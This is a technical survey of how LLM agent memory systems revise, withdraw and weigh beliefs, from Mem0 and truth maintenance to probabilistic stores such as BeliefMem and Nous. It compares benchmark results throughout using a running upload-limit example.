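Dreaming is more likely than the original Mem0 to handle the expired token correctly. If the developer includes the right sessions, the model can read the failed upload, the note about a 10 MB limit and the later discovery about the token together, and so see where the limit came from. It isn't restricted to five similar notes.

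The rule about the latest value is less helpful. It works when a limit has been raised, but a correction may supply no new value, and the latest statement may be false. If someone corrected the 10 MB limit and the agent repeated it in a later session, the most recent value would be wrong. Developers also can't rely on a dream to fix a particular note they know is false. Anthropic warns that instructions to change a specific sentence generally have no effect, and recommends editing the new store directly.

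There is little public evidence on how well dreaming works. Anthropic reports that completion rates rose about sixfold in tests by Harvey, a company whose agents do legal work, but gives no details of the tests or figures for errors in the rewritten stores.

Mem0 now offers something similar on a smaller scale with user profiles, which are structured summaries that an LLM generates from a user's memories. In both products, a model can drop an outdated claim from the version the agent reads while the original record remains elsewhere. But an agent using Mem0 normally still searches a store that contains every old memory, whereas an agent that switches to a dream's output reads only what the model kept.

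### How often models choose the right change

All these systems rely on a model to decide which notes are out of date. Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DyadMem*, tested that decision separately from the rest of the memory system. Their benchmark has 3,065 simulated histories, each with many sessions between a user and an agent. Annotators checked which entries each session should remove from the store and which it should add. The correct store after session t is

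Sₜ = Dedup(((Sₜ₋₁ ∪ Cₜ) \ Dₜ) ∪ Nₜ)

where Cₜ is the set of facts captured from the session, Dₜ the entries to delete, and Nₜ the new entries that the changes require. Dedup removes duplicates. As in the Levi identity, removal comes before addition. When the user replaces a fact, the correct change is a deletion and an addition. When the user ends something without replacing it, the correct change is a deletion alone.

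The researchers gave each model the session, the correct earlier store and the correct list of captured facts, so its errors could not come from a bad search or an earlier mistake. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which are high only if a model makes most of the right changes and few wrong ones.

| | Additions | Deletions | Share of deletions that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 open-weight models (average) | 15.5 | 21.7 | 84.1% |
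| 4 proprietary models (average) | 19.2 | 29.8 | 78.1% |

About four in five deletions removed something the model should have kept. Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro had the best deletion score, 41.0, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.4. Larger models were not consistently better. The scores exclude the roughly 60 per cent of sessions in which nothing should change, so they do not count any wrong changes a model made there.

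A deletion counts as correct only if it removes the exact entry that the annotators chose, so a model that removes a harmless near-duplicate gets no credit. The models also worked from a fixed prompt, without training for the task. Still, the strict scoring seems unlikely to explain an error rate of around 80 per cent.

A model can update its memory poorly and still answer most questions correctly. When the models had to build, update and search their own stores, the open-weight ones answered 47.7 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 90.6 per cent when they received the right memories. Part of that gap must come from facts they never stored, since they captured only about 15 per cent of what they should have. Kimi-K3 had the best result, 74.9 per cent, even though its combined score for additions and deletions was only 31.7.

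### Conflicts missed and conditions lost

An update can fail before the model makes any decision, because the model never receives the contradicted note. The original Mem0 compared each fact with five memories, regardless of the store's size. Retrieving more helps only if the search covers the store that holds the contradicted note. *MEMGUARD* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) keeps general facts, events and procedures in three separate stores and compares each new entry with the 20 most relevant ones of the same kind. This prevents a single event from overwriting a general rule, but in the upload case it would also prevent a useful comparison. The size limit is a general fact, the expired token is part of an event, and "split large files first" is a procedure, so the system would never consider the three together when writing. It links related entries across the stores, which might bring the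 three together at retrieval, but all of them would still be stored.

Often the search finds the old entry, but the model doesn't detect a conflict. In DyadMem, models did poorly even when given the correct store, which suggests that this failure is common, or at least that models are bad at judging which entries a session affects. The expired token is particularly hard because the new fact is relevant to the old note only through the note's history, which is missing.

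Merging notes can also lose a condition. Ha and colleagues give the example of a store that should contain a warning that ibuprofen can trigger symptoms in people with asthma, along with a story about a friend whose headache it cured. If the system condenses these to "ibuprofen is effective for headaches", a user with asthma may later get dangerous advice. The coding agent might merge "uploads over 10 MB fail on the free plan" with several notes about large files and keep the limit but not the fact that it applies to the free plan. No later evidence contradicts the missing condition, so a check for contradictions will not restore it.

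Ha and colleagues traced errors on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, to the earliest stage that failed. The fault arose during writing in 97.7 per cent of cases where a system answered a question that the conversation left open, and during retrieval in 63.8 per cent of cases where it gave a wrong answer to an answerable question. Their own system, which was meant to prevent contamination, updated memories correctly 71.5 per cent of the time on another benchmark, HaluMem.

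### Should a memory system erase anything?

The main argument for erasing old notes is that they can no longer mislead the agent. In Murshed's experiment, described earlier, Qwen2.5-14B did far better when the store overwrote old versions than when it kept them without showing dates. A shorter store also takes less computation to search and read. MemRSI's trained manager, which merges and replaces entries, typically needed about half as many tokens as a system that stored the whole history, and it gave better answers.

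However, a wrong deletion can be permanent, and DyadMem's results suggest that wrong deletions are frequent. In a store that only adds end dates, someone can remove a date that a model added by mistake. Murshed's result also depended on hiding the dates from the model; showing them removed nearly all of the difference.

Keeping history therefore looks like the safer choice for now, as long as withdrawn notes stay out of ordinary searches. Mem0's end dates do not guarantee this, since they only lower a memory's rank. A stronger design would mark a note as "replaced" or "never supported", exclude it from searches about the present, and keep it for questions about the past and for tracing errors. An exception is when a user asks an assistant to forget something for privacy, since they may want the record destroyed.

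### Training a model to manage memory

Most of these systems tell a general-purpose model how to edit a store and hope that it follows the instructions. Reinforcement learning instead rewards a model for edits that lead to good answers. Yan, Bahloul and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-R2*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to extract facts and then insert, update or delete memories. Its reward after a session is

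R = QA − λ · Comp

QA measures how closely answers based on the store match the correct ones. Comp is a penalty that applies once the store grows beyond a set fraction of the conversation's length, and λ controls its weight. The penalty encourages the model to remove entries as well as add them.

The difficulty lies in working out which edit deserves the credit. A common training method runs several attempts at the same task and compares each reward with the group's average:

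advantage = (r − mean) / standard deviation

This assumes that all the attempts faced the same situation, but their memory stores can differ. If one attempt deletes an important fact in session 5, it may get a low reward for session 20 even if it handles that session perfectly. Yan and colleagues therefore also pick some sessions and run each one several times, starting from the store as it was just before that session. Any difference between these runs comes from what the model did in that session. They start with histories of 8 sessions and move up to 16 and then 32, so that the model learns basic edits before its mistakes can accumulate.

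Liu and colleagues tested Memory-R2 and their own system, using the same model to answer the questions for both. Mem-Gallery and MemEye involve images, while LoCoMo is mainly text.

| | Mem-Gallery | MemEye | LoCoMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval, no memory editing | 56.3 | 32.9 | 60.2 |
| Memory-R2 | 74.0 | 67.0 | 55.8 |
| MemRSI before training | 83.8 | 64.6 | 68.8 |
| MemRSI after training | 88.0 | 70.6 | 74.0 |

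Memory-R2 did worse than ordinary retrieval on LoCoMo, the benchmark on which Yan and colleagues trained it. They used a different model to answer questions during training, which may partly explain the result. Training improved MemRSI's results on all three benchmarks, but MemRSI already had most of its lead over ordinary retrieval before training. A well-organised store may therefore matter at least as much as a model trained to edit it.

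MemRSI's training also shows why bad overwrites are hard to learn from. The system estimates the value of an edit by removing it, replaying the others and checking whether the answers change. At first it did this at the end of each session. Measuring the effect on the final store, after all later sessions, raised the score by about one point. This was the largest gain from the four training changes that Liu and colleagues kept. They attribute it to edits whose value becomes clear only later, such as an update that overwrites information needed to answer an earlier question.

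Training affects how much detail a manager keeps. In one history, a user shared 17 photographs from a nature trail. An earlier version of the trained manager condensed them into a single summary of the species, and the system answered 15 of 21 questions about the session correctly. The final version wrote a separate record for each photograph, and the system answered all 21 correctly. However, with more detail stored, the answering model more often found something that looked relevant to questions the history could not answer, so the score on such questions in Mem-Gallery fell from 90.5 before training to 86.9 after it.

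In both systems the reward depends mainly on answers to the training questions. MemRSI's manager also learns at first from example edits written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Memory-R2's size penalty can reward a manager for removing the false note about the 10 MB limit from an oversized store. But removing a true note of the same length would earn the same reward, as long as no question depended on it. And if the answering model gets the right answer despite the false note, keeping the note doesn't lower the manager's reward for that question. Better answers are therefore only indirect evidence that a trained manager has learned to remove false beliefs.

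## Withdrawing a belief and the conclusions that rested on it

Even if a memory manager correctly deletes note A (the 10 MB upload limit), note B ("split large files first") remains because it is stored separately.

Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, measured how accuracy changes when an answer based on a false fact stays in memory after the fact is corrected. They gave an assistant running on GPT-5.6 Luna or DeepSeek Flash facts about a fictional supply chain, some of them false. The assistant answered yes-or-no questions from these facts and stored the answers, and the researchers later corrected the false facts. On 462 later questions, accuracy was 90.7 per cent when an outdated answer stayed in memory and 99.6 per cent when it was removed. Replacing the outdated answer with an unrelated statement of the same length gave 99.1 per cent, so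 the drop in accuracy came from the content of the old answer and not from the extra text.

If a memory store records that belief B was inferred from belief A, it can withdraw both together. It also has to record any other support for B, so that it doesn't withdraw B when that support still holds.

### Doyle's truth maintenance system

AI researchers solved a version of this problem before AGM theory existed. Jon Doyle's 1978 master's thesis at MIT described an independent module that maintained beliefs for general problem-solving programs, according to McAllester's *Truth Maintenance* (1990). Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) explains that such programs have to make assumptions and revise their beliefs when discoveries contradict those assumptions. The module makes this possible by recording the reasons for each belief.

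The problem-solving program draws the conclusions. It passes each one to the module with a justification of the form

⟨I | O → c⟩

where c is the conclusion, I lists beliefs that must be held for the justification to work, and O lists beliefs that must not be held. The module labels every belief "in" (held) or "out" (not held) by these rules:

1. A justification is valid if everything in I is in and everything in O is out.
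2. A belief is in if it has at least one valid justification, and otherwise it is out.
3. Beliefs may not support each other in a circle.

Both lists in a premise's justification are empty, so the justification is always valid. The rule against circular justifications matters for agents that learn from their own habits. Without this rule, if an agent took its practice of splitting files as evidence of a size limit, and the limit as a reason to split files, the two beliefs could support each other indefinitely.

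A belief and its negation can both be out, so moving a belief from in to out is a contraction: it withdraws the belief without asserting that it is false. The module keeps the belief and its justifications on record. If the reason for withdrawing the belief later turns out to be wrong, the module marks it in again without repeating the inference.

### The upload example, worked twice

Let F be "the 12 MB upload failed" and T be "an expired token caused the failure". The agent records two justifications:

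- J₁ = ⟨{F} | {T} → A⟩: the failure supports a size limit unless the token explains it.
- J₂ = ⟨{A} | ∅ → B⟩: the size limit is a reason to split large files.

At first F is in and T is out, so both justifications are valid, and A and B are in. When the agent learns about the token, T comes in and J₁ stops being valid. A has no other justification, so it goes out. That makes J₂ invalid, and B goes out as well.

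Now suppose the agent also knows S, "the office connection drops any transfer that lasts more than a minute", and has recorded a third justification, J₃ = ⟨{S} | ∅ → B⟩. A goes out as before, but J₃ is still valid, so B stays in.

| | Before the news | After, if B rests on A alone | After, if B also rests on S |
|---|---|---|---|
| F: the upload failed | In | In | In |
| T: the token caused it | Out | In | In |
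| A: 10 MB limit | In | Out | Out |
| B: split large files | In | Out | In |

If the office later gets a better connection, S goes out and B finally goes with it.

This works where Mem0 and Zep have trouble, because nothing has to contradict A. But it works only if J₁ names the token as a possible exception. An agent that had never considered tokens would have recorded ⟨{F} | ∅ → A⟩, and the news about the token would have left A in place. The agent could instead list a general exception, such as "something other than file size caused the failure", but then a model has to recognise that the news falls under that exception.

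### How many reasons the store needs

A cautious agent records everything each conclusion depended on and, when a fact is corrected, rechecks every conclusion that relied on it. Most of this rechecking is wasted. In experiments by Chae and colleagues, only about a quarter of the conclusions that relied on a corrected fact were wrong after the correction.

They show that a smaller record can be enough. A set of reasons is a "certificate" for a conclusion if those reasons alone guarantee it, whatever happens to the others. In the second upload case, {A} and {S} are each a certificate for B. If the store links B only to A, then when A is withdrawn, the system withdraws B, rederives it from all its original reasons, finds S and restores B. If the store links B only to S, B correctly stays in place when A is withdrawn.

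Chae and colleagues prove that stored conclusions always match the current facts under three conditions. The system must compute each conclusion correctly, its recorded links must include a certificate, and after a correction it must recompute everything that can be reached from the corrected fact through those links, using all the original inputs.

A natural alternative, recording a reason only if removing it would have changed the conclusion, fails when B has two independent reasons. Removing either one alone would not change the conclusion, so the store records neither, and B remains even after both are gone.

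The researchers asked a model to pick the notes that materially supported each conclusion. In the longest chains of reasoning, the resulting links reached only about half of the downstream conclusions, but across all chain lengths they reached 95 to 100 per cent of the wrong ones. Random links, matched for number and accuracy, reached about two thirds. In the longest chains, GPT-5.6 Luna finished with 0.10 wrong answers per episode using the model's links, 0.04 using complete links and 0.94 with no repair.

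These conclusions followed from the facts by simple logical rules, which the model could read when it chose the links. An agent that infers a size limit from a failed upload has no such rule to read, so choosing the right links is likely to be harder.

### PACMI: a cascade through ordinary notes

*PACMI* (October 2026) presents itself as a truth maintenance system for memories written in natural language. It works as follows:

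1. Links. A graph connects notes by "supports" links, from a fact to a claim based on it, and "used by" links, from a claim to a decision that relied on it.
2. Judgement. When new evidence arrives, a model (DeepSeek V4 Flash) compares it with up to six notes. It labels each pair as a duplicate, a refinement, an update, a contradiction, compatible at different times, or unrelated.
3. Constraints. Fixed rules check these labels. New evidence can replace a note directly only if both give a value for the same single-valued property, such as a person's home city. It cannot directly replace a note that another note supports, which only the cascade can reach.
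4. Cascade. The program follows the links outwards from the replaced note, which becomes "superseded". A claim it supported becomes "needs verification", and a decision that used the claim becomes "historical only".
5. Retrieval. For questions about the present, the program adds 0.12 to the search score of an active note and 0.04 to one that needs verification. It subtracts 0.10 from a historical note and 0.22 from a superseded one. It deletes nothing.

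A separate premise checker looks for outdated assumptions in the user's question and warns the answering model about them.

The benchmark has 100 cases, each with six old notes, one new piece of evidence and three questions. PACMI got 3 of the 300 answers wrong, and the best rival, modelled on A-MEM, got 29 wrong. Most of this advantage comes from the premise checker. Without it, errors on the 100 questions that contained an outdated assumption rose from 3 to 50. Switching off the cascade raised total errors only from 3 to 11, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.057). With so few notes per case, the answering model nearly always received the new evidence anyway, so the benchmark is a weak test of how much a cascade would help in a large store.

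A system can withdraw too little or too much. One system compared with PACMI had a model rewrite notes in place, and it kept at least one outdated note in 68 per cent of cases. Another replaced only directly contradicted notes and kept at least one outdated note in every case. PACMI never kept an outdated note, but the benchmark supplied it with the correct links, and the right labels follow mechanically from those links. Its perfect score therefore shows only that the program follows links correctly.

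No system withdrew too much, because the benchmark did not test for this. It has no note that depends on a replaced note but should still be kept, as B should be when it also rests on S. PACMI's cascade does not check for remaining support, so it would mark B "needs verification" even then. This would lower B's search score by only 0.08. If the graph recorded B as a decision that used A, B would become "historical only" and its score would drop by 0.22.

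PACMI is designed for premises that change, but in the expired-token case the premise is true (the upload did fail) and the inference from it was bad. The news that the token had expired is about the cause of the failure, and A is about a size limit, so the constraints would not let the news replace A. The news could contradict an intermediate note, "the file's size caused the failure", but the constraints protect that note too if the graph records that the failed upload supports it. The news does not replace the record of the failed upload either, so nothing triggers the cascade.

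*TRACE* (2026) guards against withdrawing too many beliefs by detecting possible conflicts and judging them in separate steps. A scanner proposes many pairs of old and new statements that might conflict. A verifier then checks the original observations to determine whether the old statement could still be current. For example, a later conversation about train travel leaves an existing itinerary unchanged, but a confirmed change of destination can invalidate a recommendation tied to the old destination. These checks take time, and *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) argues that designers should weigh that time against the useful updates that a stricter system would hold back.

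### Kumiho: proofs about a graph of versions

Young Bin Park's *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (2026) takes a more formal approach. Park, whose company sells the paper's system, Kumiho, claims that it satisfies several AGM properties.

Kumiho stores each subject, such as `upload-limit`, as an item with a chain of versions. Each version is never changed once written, and a movable tag marks the current one. To revise a belief, the program adds a new version, links it to the one it supersedes and moves the tag. To withdraw a belief ("contract" it), the program removes the tag or hides the item from ordinary searches. The agent's belief base is the content of all the tagged versions.

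The proofs use a simple formal language whose basic sentences are triples, such as ⟨upload-limit, summary, "10 MB"⟩. Compound sentences are built from these triples using "not", "and", "or" and "if". The belief base contains only triples, and the logic treats them as independent, so no triple implies or contradicts another.

Over this language, Park claims to prove Success, Inclusion, Vacuity, Consistency and Extensionality, which requires logically equivalent inputs to have the same effect. He also claims two postulates for belief bases, Relevance and Core-Retainment, which let a contraction remove a belief only if that belief helped to imply the one being withdrawn. He leaves two further AGM postulates open and rejects Recovery, which requires that adding a withdrawn belief back restore everything lost with it.

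Success, Inclusion and Extensionality are straightforward here, but the independence of the triples causes problems for the other postulates. Consistency rules out almost nothing, since a store that gives the limit as both 10 MB and 100 MB counts as consistent. Vacuity fails on Park's own definitions. When the agent replaces 10 MB with 100 MB, the two triples don't conflict in the logic, so Vacuity requires the agent to keep both, but the program drops the old one.

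Relevance and Core-Retainment fail whenever one version holds several facts. If a note contains the size limit and the service's web address, withdrawing the limit also removes the address, even though the address did not help imply the limit. Park concedes this in the proof and treats sharing a note as a sufficient connection. Storing one fact per item, an option he offers, would avoid the problem.

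Even sound proofs would not cover the step that matters most for the expired token, because they begin after a model has turned sentences into triples and chosen which item to revise. Park states that both steps lie outside the proofs. If the agent files the new limit under `max-file-size` instead of `upload-limit`, both limits remain current. Park also reports that Kumiho passed all 49 automated tests of the postulates, but these check whether the program carries out its operations as specified, not whether a model picks the right belief to revise.

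Kumiho does record which items depend on which, and its AnalyzeImpact function lists the dependents of a changed belief. In Park's example, a user who liked warm colours now prefers cool ones, and the function lists an earth-tone palette chosen earlier. The palette stays current until the agent decides to change it, and B would also stay current until then.

### Whether models keep a conclusion that still has support

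If a system flags B for review, a model has to decide whether to keep B. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (November 2026) tested this judgement in ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each model answered a question from a set of evidence, E₀, then answered it again after the researchers withdrew some items, R, without saying they were false. The correct second answer is whatever follows from the remaining evidence, E₁ = E₀ \ R.

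In the simplest task, the model chooses among three candidates with different scores. It must pick the candidate who has priority, or the highest scorer if nobody does. The researchers then withdraw the statement that gives one candidate priority. The right choice stays the same if that candidate also has the highest score (answer-preserving cases) and otherwise changes to the highest scorer (answer-changing cases).

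| Task | First answer correct | Second answer correct, should stay the same | Second answer correct, should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100.0% | 46.7% | 93.1% |
| bAbI (where people are) | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% |
| FOLIO (logic) | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% |
| ProofWriter (facts and rules) | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% |

The candidate task gives the clearest evidence, because the models nearly always got the first answer right. On ProofWriter they were wrong almost half the time before anything was withdrawn, so many of the later errors may not be failures of revision. The FOLIO test cases are all variations on just 24 originals.

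A model that always rejects the candidate named in the withdrawal and picks the best of the others will get every answer-changing case right and every answer-preserving case wrong. OLMo 3 7B's scores were very close to this, at 98.9 per cent on answer-changing cases and 0.2 per cent on answer-preserving ones. Qwen3 32B scored 100 and 97.8 per cent, so not every model has this weakness.

Letting the models write a short explanation before answering raised accuracy in the answer-preserving candidate cases from 46.7 to 74.5 per cent. Some of the explanations that still led to wrong answers show the mistake clearly. Gemma 3 12B, for example, picked a candidate for having the highest score, 774, although the candidate who had lost priority had 837. The model had apparently stopped considering that candidate at all, when only the priority had been withdrawn.

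The researchers also asked the models whether they needed to look at the evidence again. Almost none answered yes before a withdrawal, and more did afterwards. On every task except choosing a candidate, the models reported less need to look again when the answer should stay the same than when it should change. Yet a model has to check the evidence to determine which case applies. The rates also varied with the wording of the question, and they don't show what the models did with the evidence.

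To examine that more directly, the researchers blocked attention (how a model uses earlier text) from the last token of the prompt to either the evidence or the model's first answer. In the answer-preserving candidate cases, blocking the evidence lowered accuracy by 12.3 points, while blocking the first answer raised it by 0.9. This suggests that the models were using the evidence and were not misled mainly by their earlier answer. But the other tasks showed no consistent pattern, and information could still reach the model through unblocked tokens. The blocked runs also used different first answers and software from the runs they were compared with.

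Telling five of the models to judge from the remaining evidence raised accuracy in answer-preserving cases by only 3.2 points on average. Fine-tuning them on each task raised accuracy by 31.5 to 53.2 points, depending on the task. Little of this gain carried over to other tasks, since training on the candidate task alone improved the other three tasks by 2.0 to 6.0 points.

A memory system could avoid part of this difficulty. The models in the study still had the withdrawn evidence, the notice of withdrawal and their old answer in the context window when they answered. A scaffold can instead give the model a fresh prompt containing only the surviving notes and the question of whether the agent should split large files. The study did not test this.

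### Noticing a change and working out the new conclusion

A model may reach the wrong conclusion even from a fresh prompt. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied facts that an assistant derives from a person's records using that person's own definitions. "Important contacts", for example, might mean anyone with at least a certain number of one-off meetings in recent weeks. When the researchers changed the definitions, a memory system that detected none of the changes gave correct values for about 7.5 per cent of the affected items, compared with about 6.7 per cent for one that detected nearly every change and had Qwen3.5-9B derive the values again.

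They express accuracy on changed items as

accuracy = (1 − m)r + ma

where m is the share of changes the memory misses, r is the share of re-derived values that are right, and a is the share of the remaining values that are right anyway. If a memory notices everything, m is 0 and accuracy equals r, so better detection can't make up for poor re-derivation. On items that depend on a definition, none of the four open-weight models re-derived more than 25 per cent of the changed values correctly, whereas exact calculation got at least 91 per cent right. Having the model write a small program to compute each value closed most of the gap. A Claude model that could see every relevant record came close to exact calculation without one.

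Xu and colleagues also tested links built from the records the model cited when it first derived an item. These links caught every change of definition but missed new records that should have counted towards an item. For example, a list of important contacts is linked to the past meetings cited for it, but not to next week's meeting with someone new. The news about the token is also a new record, so the agent could not have cited it when it wrote A. Even a complete list of A's sources would omit it, and a model has to make the connection when the news arrives.

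## Storing degrees of confidence

When the coding agent turned one failed upload into the note "the upload service rejects files over 10 MB", it left out the other possible causes and the fact that a single failure is weak evidence for any of them. That is partly why the news about the expired token was so hard to connect to the note. If the agent had stored several possible causes, each with a probability, it could have used the news to update those probabilities.

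Probabilities also affect which actions look worthwhile. Suppose uploading a large file whole takes one minute and splitting it takes four. If the agent tries the whole file first and splits it only after a failure, the expected time is 1 + 4p minutes, where p is the probability that the limit exists. Trying the whole file first is therefore quicker than splitting straight away if p is below 0.75. An agent that treats the limit as a fact in effect sets p to 1, so it never tries the whole file. This is how the self-reinforcing error described earlier begins.

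### BeliefMem: rival conclusions under one heading

BeliefMem, the system that *Belief Memory* introduced in May 2026, files conclusions under attributes, such as the status of an interface. Rival conclusions can sit under the same attribute, and the agent reads them together with their probabilities. The store changes as follows:

1. Extract. An LLM reads the new observations, lists the conclusions they support, and gives each a strength from 0 to 1.
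2. Add. The program stores a new conclusion with that strength as its probability, after forcing the number into the range 0.7 to 0.9.
3. Merge. If an observation of strength Δ supports a conclusion already stored with probability p, the new probability is min(1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), 0.99).
4. Cut. If the observation supports a rival under the same attribute, the program lowers the old conclusion to 0.25 and archives its earlier value.

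The merging formula, called noisy-OR, treats each piece of evidence as a separate chance of establishing the conclusion, so the conclusion fails only if every piece fails. Two pieces of evidence with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 combine to 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. Since the formula can only raise a conclusion's probability, only the cut can lower it, and the size of the cut does not depend on the evidence for either side. One observation in favour of a rival takes a conclusion down to 0.25, even if fifty observations had raised it to 0.99.

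Under these rules, the most recently supported conclusion always ranks first, much as it would in a store that overwrites. But here the lower-ranked conclusion stays visible and can recover. One more supporting observation of strength 0.7 would raise its confidence from 0.25 back to 0.78.

In the upload case, the result depends largely on the attribute under which the agent stored its guess. If the attribute was "cause of the failed upload", the agent would lower its confidence in the file-size explanation to 0.25 after the news about the token, without asserting that there is no limit. This is close to the contraction needed here. The news would change nothing if the attribute was "maximum file size".

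On LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, BeliefMem with GPT-4o-mini averaged 42.4 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answers. Mem0 scored 35.2 when the researchers ran it and 41.0 according to its developers. On ALFWorld's household tasks, with Qwen3-Next-80B, BeliefMem averaged 59.9 per cent success. The next-best method, ReadAgent, which stores the gist of long texts, averaged 54.0, and an agent with no memory averaged 22.4. BeliefMem did best with 1,500 example runs, half of those available. It scored 58.7 with all 3,000, but 52.5 with 1,000 and 53.3 with 2,000, both below ReadAgent, so some of its lead may be luck.

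Hiding the probabilities while still showing every candidate reduced success on ALFWorld from 59.9 to 51.8 per cent. Keeping only the most likely conclusion reduced it to 28.7 per cent, but that drop probably exaggerates the value of uncertainty. The same version scored 22.6 on LoCoMo, far below Mem0, which also stores single conclusions, so it must have had other weaknesses.

A more relevant experiment tested correction. It updated 102 badly wrong conclusions from the ALFWorld memory ten times each with a mixture of sound and misleading observations. Afterwards, BeliefMem ranked the right conclusion above the wrong one nearly twice as often as a store that held a single conclusion.

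### Nous: Bayes' rule with a source's reliability

Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, describes a memory called Nous that stays closer to textbook probability. For each attribute of each person or thing, it stores probabilities for the possible values. These sum to 1, so evidence for one value counts against the others. How much the evidence shifts the probabilities depends on the reliability of its source.

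Suppose belief in the 10 MB limit stands at 0.8 and a source denies that there is one. By Bayes' rule, the new belief is

P(limit | denial) = 0.8(1 − r) / [0.8(1 − r) + 0.2r]

If the source is right 90 per cent of the time, belief falls to 0.08 / 0.26, or 0.31. If it is right 60 per cent of the time, belief falls only to 0.73, which is still just low enough to make the whole upload worth trying on the timings above. A source that is right half the time leaves belief unchanged. Four independent denials from sources that are right 60 per cent of the time would lower belief to 0.44, which is a smaller drop than one denial at 90 per cent produces.

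Nous also records how surprising each observation was, measured as −log₂ P, where P is the probability Nous had assigned to the observed value. The denial measures 2.3 bits, whereas a confirmation would have measured 0.3. Each log entry contains the distribution before and after the change, the surprise, and the text that prompted the change, so a developer can trace how a belief reached its current level.

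Beliefs that receive no new evidence drift towards uncertainty. After a time t, the probability of each value is

pₜ = λᵗp₀ + (1 − λᵗ) / n

where n is the number of possible values and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the belief fades. With two values, a belief of 0.8 has dropped to 0.65 by the time λᵗ reaches one half. This suits an upload limit that the operators may change without notice, because the agent becomes readier to test the limit even if nobody contradicts it. In BeliefMem, age lowers a note's rank in a search but leaves its probability alone.

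### When the Bayesian step helps

To test whether any of this improved answers, Singh switched off parts of Nous and ran it on 385 LoCoMo questions. In one variant, the newest value replaced the old one (last-write-wins). In another, the agent saw only the most likely value for an attribute instead of every value ever recorded for it.

| Version of Nous | Answers an LLM judge accepted | Word-overlap score |
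|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69.6 | 36.8 |
| Last-write-wins instead of Bayes | 72.5 | 36.3 |
| Likeliest value only | 66.6 | 35.4 |

The Bayesian step made no useful difference. The plain list of past values helped more, especially on questions whose answers were lists. Decay never took effect during the evaluation, so whether it works is unknown.

Singh attributes this to the LoCoMo conversations, in which people mostly state a fact once or replace it with a newer one that is true. Nous also gave every statement the same reliability. Under those conditions, Bayes' rule mostly favours whatever someone said last or often. In a simulation without a language model, Bayes' rule with equal reliabilities found the current value 67 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for last-write-wins. When the simulation supplied each source's true reliability, Bayes' rule found it 100 per cent of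 the time, while last-write-wins stayed at 74 per cent.

Singh then had an LLM estimate reliability from wording, so that "confirmed" raised the estimate and "I think" lowered it. Singh also wrote 60 scenarios in which statements about one fact conflicted. The last column shows the results for an LLM that read all the statements in order.

| Type of scenario | Last-write-wins | Most frequent value | Nous | LLM reading everything |
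|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable fact, noisy statements | 42 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Reliable and unreliable sources disagree | 25 | 0 | 100 | 83 |
| The fact changes once, clearly | 100 | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| The fact has only just changed | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| True statements hedged, false ones confident | 42 | 50 | 0 | 17 |

Nous beats last-write-wins only in the first two rows, where statements contradict one another and differ in reliability. In the last row it is wrong every time. The perfect scores elsewhere owe much to the design, since Singh wrote the scenarios so that confident statements were true and hesitant ones false. Whether people's confidence tracks the truth that closely in real conversations is an open question. (Capping the weight of untrusted sources, however confident their wording, also limits the harm from memories that an attacker plants, though it slows true corrections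 from the same sources.)

These results make LoCoMo a poor test of how well a memory system handles uncertainty. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports a score of 93.6 per cent on it but still lists calibrated confidence as future work. BeliefMem's lead on the same benchmark is therefore weak evidence for the value of its probabilities.

The scores are also hard to compare. An LLM judge gave Nous an average of 60.0 on the full benchmark, but the same answers scored 32.5 on strict word overlap. Singh reports that Nous and A-MEM each won two of the four question types, with Nous 39 points ahead on questions about time. But *Belief Memory* lists the same A-MEM scores under different headings, and Singh appears to have mislabelled them. With the headings corrected, Nous leads by about 5 points on questions about time, ties on questions about a single fact, and trails slightly on the other two types.

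### Where the probabilities come from

An LLM assigns BeliefMem's evidence strengths while extracting facts, and the system's developers say that these numbers are not calibrated probabilities. Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, claims given 0.8 are true about 80 per cent of the time. BeliefMem also raises any strength below 0.7 to 0.7, which makes calibration even less likely. If the LLM rates one failed upload as evidence of strength 0.3 for a size limit, the program stores 0.7.

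Reliability is hard to estimate from wording. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that LLMs attach higher probabilities than people do to both positive and negative expressions of likelihood. Singh's extractor gave hedged statements an average reliability of 0.23. When there are two possible values, Bayes' rule treats a statement with reliability below 0.5 as evidence against what it claims. A colleague who says "I think they dropped the limit" would therefore raise the agent's belief that the limit still applies from 0.8 to 0.93. A hedged remark should have a reliability near 0.5, so that it changes the agent's belief only slightly. The flaw did no harm in most of Singh's scenarios because the hedged statements there were usually false.

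Other designs rely less on the model's own estimate. *CALM* (2026) assigns fixed weights according to the kind of source. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) estimates the probability of error from the model's stated confidence and the note's age, source and consistency with other notes, and fits this estimate to cases where the outcome is known. The second approach is sounder in principle, but fitting it requires checked outcomes, and few agents learn why a task such as an upload failed.

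### How well models weigh evidence

A store can also leave the whole calculation to the model, which must then adjust its probabilities by the right amount. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, tested this with Llama-3.1-70B in two-player poker. They compared 1,084 of the model's stated beliefs with two exact calculations, one based only on the cards and one that also used the opponent's actions. The beliefs were closer to the cards-only calculation. The difference was only 0.014 on a distance measure that cannot exceed 1, but the beliefs were a poor match in other ways too. The model gave weak "trash" hands a probability of 17 per cent when the correct figure was 66 per cent.

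The model changed its beliefs three to six times too much as play went on. The size of each change was almost unrelated to the strength of the evidence (a correlation of about 0.06), so the model was reacting to the opponent's actions but neglecting what they implied.

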